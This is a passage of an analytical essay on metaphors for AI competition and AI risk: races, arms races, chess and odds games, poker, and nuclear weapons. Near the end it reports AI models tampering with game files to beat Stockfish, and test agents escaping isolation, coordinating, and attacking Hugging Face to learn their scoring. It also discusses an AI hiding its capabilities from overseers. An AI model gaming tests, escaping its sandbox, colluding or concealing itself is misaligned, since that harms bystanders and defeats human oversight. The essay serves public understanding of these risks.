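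| Options | Build more or less | Speed up, slow down, drop out | Also share safety research, restrict chip exports, make rules |
| Payoffs | Both sides pay, and both can lose a war | The first takes the prize, and the rest miss it | A lead may be valuable, and a disaster could harm everyone |
| Information | Some weapons are visible, intentions are not | Everyone can see who is ahead | Released models are visible, unreleased ones and intentions are not |
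| Timing | No end | Ends when someone arrives | Disputed |
| Agreements | Treaties | Agreeing to slow down is cheating | Possible, but hard to check |

The last row matters most to anyone hoping for an agreement. Runners who agree to slow down are fixing the race, and competition law treats some agreements between companies similarly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support. But countries in an arms race can sign a treaty without cheating anyone, and some have. "Arms race" sounds more alarming than "race", but it reminds an audience that a treaty is possible.

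Those treaties depended on what each side could observe. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. The later SALT agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites can't show whether a data center is building a better AI model or answering customers' questions.

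The difficulty of observing a rival is also behind the security dilemma. If a government arms in self-defense, its rival sees only more weapons and arms in response, and both end up less secure although neither wanted to attack. In Richardson's equations, *k* and *l* produce this effect by making each country react to the other's arms regardless of why it has them. A finish-line race has no security dilemma, because a runner who trains harder doesn't threaten the other runners' safety.

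### The case for calling it a race

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026). According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan also compares the contest with the space race.

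On September 13, 2026, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether the AI industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He added that winning would help to address the risks, ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported. Later that month he said that the race would have only a winner and a loser, with no second place. MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, notes that he named no deadline or terms of competition.

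The rivalry between the United States and China is real. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and each country has since restricted exports that the other's technology industry needs. History also supports the belief that a lead brings power, and some of the best evidence comes from Paul Scharre, a critic of the arms race comparison. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the American security think tank CNAS, reports that Europe, which industrialized first, increased its share of the world's manufacturing output from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. European countries came to dominate those that industrialized later without crossing any finish line, although it took them decades.

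Amodei gives the most careful version of the argument, because he wants to slow down but fears losing the lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He gives two reasons. First, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so American restraint alone would not remove the danger. Second, if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this argument, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

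In a second essay in November, Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By then Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American company delayed for six weeks and Chinese developers kept going, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

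Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but they describe different payoffs. Trump's race has only a winner and a loser, so it is zero-sum. In Amodei's version, a careless winner can ruin everyone, so China also has a reason to slow down.

Bauschard, a debate teacher who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, objects that Amodei never says what the lead is in. One country might have the better model while the other has more robots in factories. Drones also need minerals, engineers and supply chains, which a high score on an AI test doesn't provide. This is a good objection to treating the lead as a single quantity. Bauschard is less fair in claiming that Amodei assumes AI will stay obedient once China has it, since the quoted passage begins with the risk that it won't.

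### Whether there is a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. Weapons technology has always spread to other countries able to build it, and software is easier to copy than hardware. A temporary lead would become permanent only if the leading country used it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. If this is what politicians mean by winning, Arbel and Tokson say, they should tell the public.

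People who want to win the race also disagree about what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes two definitions. Officials under President Biden came to think that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some of Trump's advisers dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. For David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Sacks's version has no finish line, because a country that gains market share can lose it again.

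The main argument for a real finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If progress becomes fast enough, a short lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. If a rival is three months behind and AI systems double in ability every year, the leader's systems are 19 percent more capable. If they double every month, the leader's systems are eight times as capable, which might be enough to disable the rival before it catches up.

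Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will stay that fast. They say that diminishing returns are normal in technology and that chips and electricity will eventually limit progress. By their account, China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. They published this in May 2026, and by September Amodei was writing that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This makes their doubts harder to rely on, though a few months of faster progress don't show that a leader could stay ahead once its rivals used the same method. Arbel and Tokson also concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and answer that deploying it before anyone knows how to align it would be reckless. That is a good reason not to race, but it accepts that the race may have a finish line.

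### Knowledge that spreads to rivals

A runner who speeds up leaves the others behind, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the leader in AI often helps its rivals advance too, because its discoveries leak. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

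Arbel and Tokson themselves give two counterexamples. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper, whereas AI knowledge spreads through publications, online access to models, and researchers who change jobs.

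But AI development also depends on advanced chips, which are products of lithography. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this the real American advantage, rather than the few months' lead in research. If he is right, only a small part of the lead can leak away, and a government could protect the rest with export controls while slowing the research down.

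Leakiness also weakens the claim that slowing down hands the lead to China. If Chinese companies are a few months behind because they copy American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down. The lead would shrink only to the extent that Chinese companies make their own discoveries, and Arbel and Tokson think Chinese companies have been better placed to do that since o1. The picture of two runners in separate lanes leaves out copying, even though the effect of an American slowdown depends heavily on how much of Chinese progress comes from it.

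### Whether AI is a weapon

Scharre's main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile. He cites Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". According to Transformer, China's top economic planning body has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

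Supporters of the metaphor can reply that armies use general-purpose technologies too. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the military to integrate AI into many of its systems and said that "speed wins". Scharre rejects the term "arms race", but he grants that countries may be in a technology race and warns that if militaries believe they are racing, they may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

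AI's many uses can even make the security dilemma worse. Missiles are recognizable as weapons, but a country that sees its rival building data centers can't tell whether they will be used to serve hospitals or to plan cyberattacks, and may prepare for the attacks. The objection that AI has many uses is most useful against the idea of a finish line, since electricity also has many uses and no country ever won a race for it.

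### Whether race talk causes racing

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making countries feel insecure and less willing to cooperate. In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. Arbel and Tokson likewise think each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, so describing a race helps to start one.

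This claim has a weaker and a stronger version in Richardson's equations. In the weaker version, hostile speeches only add to grievances, and a stable pair of countries will arm more and then level off. In the stronger version, the speeches make each country react more strongly to whatever the other builds, which can turn a stable build-up into a runaway one.

A researcher testing whether race talk causes racing would have to rule out other reasons the two occur together. If the talk only reports a race, it should follow real changes in what the rival can do, and a speech made without such a change should have no effect on spending. If the talk causes racing, spending should rise or safety testing shrink after such a speech, and the people who made the decision should cite the speech in their records. If companies both talk about the race and build quickly because they want the money, they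 should talk about it more when a contract or a regulation is at stake.

There is some evidence for each explanation. American alarm about a race followed China's 2017 plan, as we would expect if the talk described a real race. Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when senators were questioning him over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a secret Chinese project, and one of them concluded that it was a sales pitch. The best evidence that the talk itself does harm is an anecdote from a researcher who was in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. The researcher recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

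Transformer also reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, although some Chinese executives do want to build AGI. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that a Chinese state race to AGI is a fiction. But it counts against the view that the fiction is self-fulfilling, because the Chinese government still doesn't seem to have joined the race after about eight years of American talk about one. He could answer that self-fulfilling prophecies take time, or that the talk has mainly sped up the American side. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, though worry about real Chinese progress could also explain the increase. A 2019 survey experiment on arms race messages doesn't settle the question, because it tested members of the public, who don't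 set these budgets.

For now, the claim that talk of a race will bring one about is a plausible forecast. There is little evidence that such talk makes negotiation harder, and even less that it makes governments build more. The article in *Transformer* doesn't add independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, since its author co-wrote the underlying paper with him.

### Who uses race language

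Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined about 300,000 words of text from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from legislative committee meetings, and sorted its metaphors into 22 common frames. Industry speakers fairly consistently described a race, while civil servants preferred a journey with steps and milestones but often no stated destination. Advocates and academics used many metaphors, including war. Stone thinks the race and the journey sound so alike that legislators hear industry and the civil service agreeing, even though only industry states a destination.

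He also thinks that advocates who talk about war without naming an enemy lead the public to supply one, usually a foreign state, and then to want a national champion to beat it. He didn't test this guess, or his inference that industry speakers choose their metaphor deliberately. They may talk alike simply because they work in the same business. He gives no frequencies, so a reader can't tell how much more often people in industry speak of a race than others do.

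Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It counted any description of AI as a competition, including a "Cold War" and a "battle for talent". The number of articles with such descriptions grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most used the idea to explain events, while a smaller but growing share used it to call for change or criticized it. In the United States, those calls for change came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

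Both studies associate the race with industry, but CSET covered only three outlets and called its findings provisional. The articles it studied end three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Stone presented his findings in August 2024. Neither study covers how people have talked about AI since the White House made winning the race its official policy.

### The race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how people use the arms race story to argue that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar argument in 2025.

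Abiri accepts the aim of national security and argues that deregulation would serve it only if the lead it produced lasted, rules slowed companies down a lot, and the extra speed outweighed the safety given up. He doubts that the lead would last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to regulating the training of AI models. He argues that the extra speed wouldn't outweigh the lost safety, because deregulation would spread cyber and biological weapons capabilities and leave countries with AI systems they can't control.

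Someone can fully accept the race and still reject the Regulation Sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change America's position by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. The figures are rough, but given this estimate, opponents of a rule should have to say how much it would slow anyone down.

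Race language can also support rules. One of Stone's examples of industry race talk is Amodei telling senators that, as companies race to be first, "testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints". But as Stone notes, the rules of a race exist to make the victory fair, and people don't use them to decide whether to hold the race.

### Changing the speed or the prize

Many people who dislike the race metaphor try to repair it. The physicist Max Tegmark has called AI development a "suicide race", and Arbel and Tokson describe a race toward a brick wall. Both phrases keep the image of a race but replace the prize with death. They fit the case in which pacing is best whatever the other side does, and anyone who accepts them has no reason to envy the leader. But they don't explain why anyone is racing. People who think disaster is possible but not certain will see a gamble rather than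 suicide, and may still prefer that their own country be the one to take it.

With the phrase "pace the frontier", Amodei proposes changing the speed of the race. He says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. But "pace" has several meanings. Parrack thinks of runners who hold back early in a long race and avoid setbacks, so they may lose no time overall. Bauschard writes that the United States should "pace" China, "to use Amodei's term", but he seems to mean keeping up, since his examples involve matching Chinese drones and other weapons. A listener could endorse the phrase in that sense while opposing any slowdown.

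The phrase also raises the question of who sets the pace, since in a race the leader usually does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei did propose limits on chip exports along with the slowdown, so a reader didn't have to be especially hostile to see it that way. Critics on the other side thought he was conceding too much, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

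The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Rivals are more likely to offer this kind of support than to commit to slowing down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the former Treasury official Connor Martin says the companies seem to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

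News reports often turned "pace" into "brakes". ChinaTechNews wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to "put the brakes on", and in November one reaction to his second essay was that Google was not "pumping the brakes". Brakes slow only one vehicle, and its driver can use them without asking anyone. Braking is sensible on a mountain road but means losing in a race, so a speaker who talks about a race for ten minutes and then asks for brakes has already given the audience a reason to refuse.

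*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly replaces the race metaphor with a road. Amodei writes of slowing down enough to navigate a treacherous stretch, and proposes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He still uses "Race to the Top" for competition over safety practices, and has to explain that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Many readers would take the phrase that way, because the first to finish a race wins.

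"Speed limit" answers several of the six questions better than "brakes" does. A speed limit applies to every driver, somebody enforces it, and it protects people who aren't driving. For AI, the limit is a waiting period. Anthropic now keeps a new frontier model out of most research on future models for 14 days, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and others reported. In a September piece on Amodei's first essay, The New Indian Express objected that nobody has built a speedometer for self-improvement. A waiting period avoids part of that problem, because an inspector needs to know only whether the period has ended and what the company is using the model for.

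A speed limit also applies only in the country that sets it. When Freedom Bunker reported the proposal, it remarked sarcastically that China would surely adopt one too. Anyone who uses the phrase "speed limit" should expect that reply and be ready to say what an agreement with China would contain and how each side would check that the other was complying.

In all these versions, AI is the prize, the vehicle or the wall at the end of the track, so they leave out Grace's worry that the AI itself may win.

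## Chess and the superhuman opponent

Speakers who want to present the AI itself as a possible winner often describe a chess game between humanity and a computer that is far better than any person. Chess is also an older metaphor for rivalry between states, in which a ban on chip exports is a move and the other government is planning its reply. That older metaphor assumes that the players are roughly equal and that AI is one of their pieces, whereas in the game against the computer, AI is a player that humanity has no hope of beating.

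Both uses carry over the same features of the game. Two players start with equal forces and can see everything on the board. The rules never change. Whatever helps one player hurts the other, the game has a clear end, and the loser can ask for a rematch.

| | Chess | Rival states | People and a superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Many states, and companies that make their own choices | Many people, perhaps many AI systems |
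| Options | Legal moves | Also trade, alliances, new technology | Anything physically possible |
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both can gain, and both can face ruin | Depend on the AI's aims |
| Information | Complete | Capabilities and intentions partly hidden | People may not know that a conflict exists |
| Timing | Turns, a clear end, a rematch | No turns and no agreed end | The AI may act much faster, and a loss may be permanent |
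| Agreements | A draw | Treaties, if each side can check the other | Unclear whether either side could trust a promise |

### States as chess players

Chess is a better metaphor than a race in one respect, because a chess player has to work out how the opponent will respond, while a runner can win without paying attention to anyone else. A government that restricts chip exports needs to think like the chess player, because its rival may respond by building its own chip factories.

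Chess misrepresents the payoffs of AI rivalry between countries, because the players can't both lose and the only thing they can agree on is a draw. Chess is zero-sum and none of the four racing-and-pacing games was, so it can't represent any of them. An official who thinks of a summit as a chess match will distrust any proposal the other side likes, including a shared warning system for AI accidents that would protect both countries. Chess pieces also go where the player puts them, so the metaphor hides how AI companies lobby their governments and sell to foreign customers.

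Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, contrasted chess with Go in his 2011 book *On China*. Chess players start with all their pieces on the board and try to win decisively by trapping the king. Go players start with an empty board, add stones one at a time, surround territory in several places at once, and may win by a very small margin. Kissinger thought the games reflected Western and Chinese approaches to strategy. That claim is hard to test, but the difference between the games is useful. David Sacks's version of winning, a world that runs on American technology, is closer to Go, because market share is like territory and there is no equivalent of checkmate.

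Go has a kind of standoff, called *seki*, in which whoever attacks first loses their own stones, so both players leave the position alone. This resembles deterrence, but the players are still dividing a fixed board, and a point for one counts against the other. Replacing chess with Go therefore corrects the timing of the metaphor but still leaves out the possibility that both sides gain or both lose.

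### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, set out the idea behind the second metaphor in *Belief in Intelligence* in 2008. He asked what his belief that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a brilliant player led him to expect. He could predict that Kasparov would win, but not what his next move would be. He could only guess the best move he could find himself, and he would have made the same guess for a lesser grandmaster.

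Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this chess comparison to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Skeptics often ask how exactly an AI would defeat humanity. Anyone who could list a chess engine's winning moves in advance could play them, and would be as strong as the engine. So if a weaker player can't say how they will lose, that is no reason to doubt that they will.

In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

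1. People may build an AI far better than they are at achieving goals in the real world.
2. That AI's goals would conflict with theirs.
3. In a conflict, the far more capable side almost always wins.

It follows that people would almost certainly lose, whether or not anyone could say how. Chess supports only the third premise. It also removes an objection without supplying positive evidence, because people would be unable to name the AI's winning move even if it had none. We can be confident that a chess engine will win because engines have beaten people in very many games.

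### The rating gap

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns such a record into a prediction. If *D* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

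TechSpot puts the rating of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at around 3,653. That is nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. With that gap, Carlsen at his best should score about one point in 100 games, for example by drawing two and losing 98. This estimate is approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

Nobody can calculate *D* for humanity and an AI, because they have no record of games. Anyone who uses the metaphor assumes that skill at getting things done in the world is enough like skill at chess for a large gap to have the same effect.

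A rating also compresses many abilities into one number. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman puts himself in the same top tier as his town's chess champion because he knows one opening especially well. In a passage quoted by apriiori (2025) in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, another character admits that the single rating gap stands for many small differences in skill across different positions, but says that these differences mostly favor the same player.

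Superhuman programs don't always beat weaker players. *Human games*, by Tony Wang and his colleagues, describes training a program that reliably beats KataGo, a Go program strong enough to beat top professionals. Wang, a novice, then beat the new program convincingly. No single list of ratings can fit those results. The new program exploited a subtle flaw in KataGo, but it did poorly against other versions of KataGo. This gives people some hope of finding a weakness they can use against a superhuman system, provided they can practice against it first and the next version has the same weakness.

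Defenders of the metaphor reply that an opponent can have weaknesses and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes this argument using positions that the engine misjudges. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes such a position from a game played in April 2025. A human could readily see that the opposing engine, Leela Chess Zero, had built a fortress that Stockfish's pieces couldn't enter, but Stockfish evaluated the position as an almost certain win. The game was a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match, and it would beat any of the humans who could see the fortress.

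### Taking pieces away from the engine

People currently control the world's factories, power stations and armies, so a chess game with equal starting forces is a poor picture of a conflict with a new AI. Chess can represent this imbalance with a game at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

Robert Miles, an AI safety educator, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The blogger titotal answered him in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* using odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. titotal estimated his rating at about 1,100, which gave him roughly a one in 1.3 million chance against the chess engine Stockfish. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in 10. He exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual values, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead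 of 30 percent. Exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave him with 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, on a much simpler board.

With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more to get a win. He concluded that intelligence can't overcome a large enough imbalance of resources, and that a rogue AI might face one that large if people discovered it early.

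Stockfish, though, is designed for games that start level. Developers working with the open-source project Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions for playing with missing pieces, and these do far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of two matches from 2024, and Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes Benjamin's final score. McShane reports one of the matches played by Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports another in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The last two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

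| The engine gives up | Human side | Time for each human | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 (standard network) | Mostly 3 minutes | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 (specialized network) | Partly 3 minutes | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 2 wins, 5 draws, 1 loss |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz (a few minutes) | Lost 14–2 |
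| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes | Won 20–14 |

(Most of these games also added a few seconds per move.)

The extra rook helped the humans greatly. The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2,166, and a player at that level with no handicap could expect to score about one point in 5,000 games against an engine of Stockfish's rating. With the rook, they scored 29 percent of the possible points. They still lost the match, though until recently most chess players would have said that an extra rook was enough to win.

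Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and both played with an extra knight, and the main difference between their matches was the engine's network. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* why an ordinary engine plays badly from behind. It evaluates moves against perfect replies, so it rates them all as losing and picks the one that would delay defeat longest against another engine. The specialized versions search less deeply, so they play moves that a human opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Without its queen, the engine did best when it searched only about 800 positions per move.

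titotal's easy wins therefore depended on an opponent that wasn't trying to exploit human mistakes. By December 2025, a player needed to be nearly an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the specialized engine without its queen. titotal's general point survives, since enough extra material beats any engine. But nobody can find out how much is enough by testing against an opponent that plays badly from behind, and in chess the answer changed within a year. The engine does have one advantage that an AI in a real conflict might lack. Its developers could tune it against programs that imitate human players, and nobody can rehearse a conflict with all of humanity that way.

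The result also depends on how much time the humans have. Giving rook odds, the engine played at a rating of about 2,909 against grandmasters in blitz, but only about 2,321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes. If people have months to respond to an AI, their advantages will count for more than if they have hours.

Skill in using the advantage also matters. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to an 1,800-rated player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose it through a blunder. This supports another of titotal's suggestions, that people working with a weaker AI they can control might defeat a much stronger rogue AI. Controlling most of the world's computers should be worth more to people who have competent help in using them. But they would have to be able to trust the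 weaker AI, and the metaphor leaves out that question because chess has only two players.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, suggests that the odds results are also biased in the engine's favor, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder handicap. A reader added that people may resign early because the engine always accepts a rematch. Rematches also help people learn. Xiong, the only player to win the queen-for-knight challenge, had a losing record on his first day. People can also learn from small AI accidents, but not from one that kills everybody.

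A reader of titotal's post gave the best defense of the engine argument. The reader argued that people can use their greater resources only if they know there is a fight, and a capable AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. Catching it early would therefore also be a contest of skill. This is a serious problem for titotal's scenario, although the AI would have to hide from people who own the computers it runs on and can inspect its activity.

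### Luck, secrets and slow experiments

Unlike chess, poker involves chance and hidden cards, and its results are much less predictable over a short session. Suppose, for illustration, that a better poker player wins an average of 5 chips per 100 hands from a weaker one, and that luck typically moves the result by 90 chips either way (the standard deviation).

| Hands played | Chance that the better player is ahead |
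|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The poker program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. If a conflict with an AI were more like a single evening of poker, a big difference in skill might not decide the outcome. The world also has many processes, such as the weather, that even a brilliant forecaster can't predict far ahead.

Defenders of the chess comparison can reply that a good poker player folds bad hands. An AI that could wait would choose when to act, and it could change its plan as events unfolded without having to predict them all. As titotal concedes, hidden information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against one another also tend to help the more capable side. Chess suggests that an AI would almost certainly win. Poker makes that less certain because it involves luck, but hidden information may hurt people more than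 luck helps them.

A chess engine can also work out everything it needs from the rules, while someone developing a drug has to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and six months of experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would finish the thinking in about four hours, but the experiments would still take six months. During that time, people might notice the experiments or stop supplying the laboratory.

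The usual answer is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments, runs more of them at once, and learns more from each. Another is that an AI might need no new science if it could use existing weapons or persuade people to help it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on facts about laboratories and people, and a speaker who uses chess to argue that an AI would win quickly has given no evidence for those facts.

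### Whether the AI would be an opponent

The rules of chess make the players opponents. Calling an AI an opponent assumes that its aims would oppose ours, which is the second premise of the engine argument and one of the most disputed claims about AI risk.

Chess players rarely treat engines as opponents. TechSpot describes professionals using them to prepare openings, practice and analyze finished games. Someone who hears the chess metaphor could therefore reasonably conclude that superhuman AI will be very useful.

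Yudkowsky answers the objection about aims by saying that the AI doesn't have to hate anyone. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so an indifferent AI could still come into conflict with people. The comparison with gorillas makes the same point, since their survival now depends on humans who bear them no grudge. Stockfish is a good example of an opponent without malice. But it is a safe coach partly because it has no goals beyond the game, so its usefulness is weak evidence that an AI with wider goals would be safe.

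Chess players' aims are completely opposed, but the aims of an AI indifferent to people could still partly overlap with theirs. If the AI wanted electricity and people wanted to stay alive, each side might prefer an arrangement that provided both things to a damaging fight. This is much less reassuring if the AI could win while losing little, since it would then have little reason to bargain. The disagreement is about how far the aims would overlap and how much each side would lose in a fight, and neither question can arise in chess.

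### Leaving the board

These differences mostly suggest that chess exaggerates the danger, but its fixed rules can also make people underestimate it. Stockfish makes only legal moves, while a more general AI may not treat the game's rules as limits. Fortune (2025) reported an experiment in which Palisade Research told several AI models to win a game against Stockfish. Many of them cheated, in some cases by tampering with the game's files.

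A much larger example followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

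In the chess metaphor, the test was the board and Hugging Face was a bystander. The agents were supposed to play separately inside a closed area, but they cooperated and attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring. The test was about hacking, so their ability to hack is less surprising than their failure to stay within its limits. The incident weakens the reassurance people might take from odds games. A player who starts without a queen can get one only by moving a pawn across the whole board, whereas an AI that gets out of its assigned computers may find more computers, money or allies. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm people or could have won a wider conflict.

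A chess player can't beat Stockfish by unplugging it, but people dealing with AI can disconnect a system, change the test or decide not to build the next model. But they may not act in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

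## Nuclear weapons, new species and ordinary technology

A chess player has no way to contain an engine, but OpenAI could contain its agents once it noticed them. Other comparisons imply very different things about human control. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, a few governments control it. If it is like a new species, it may end up deciding what happens to people. If it is like electricity, the companies that sell it and the officials who regulate it stay responsible for it.

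### The bomb and the Manhattan Project

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may have in mind the bomb's destructive power, the government project that built it, the deterrence that has discouraged its use, or the treaties that limit it. These comparisons lead to conflicting advice. Someone thinking of the Manhattan Project wants a government to spend heavily and hurry, while someone thinking of arms control wants several governments to inspect one another and build less.

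Comparing AI to a nuclear bomb conveys that a technology can kill vast numbers of people who had no say in building it. But a bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, so it is a poor comparison for software that acts without orders. Warheads also have no customers, whereas a model that could help an attacker may earn its owner money every day. And nobody can copy a warhead over the internet, but someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run as many copies as their computers can handle.

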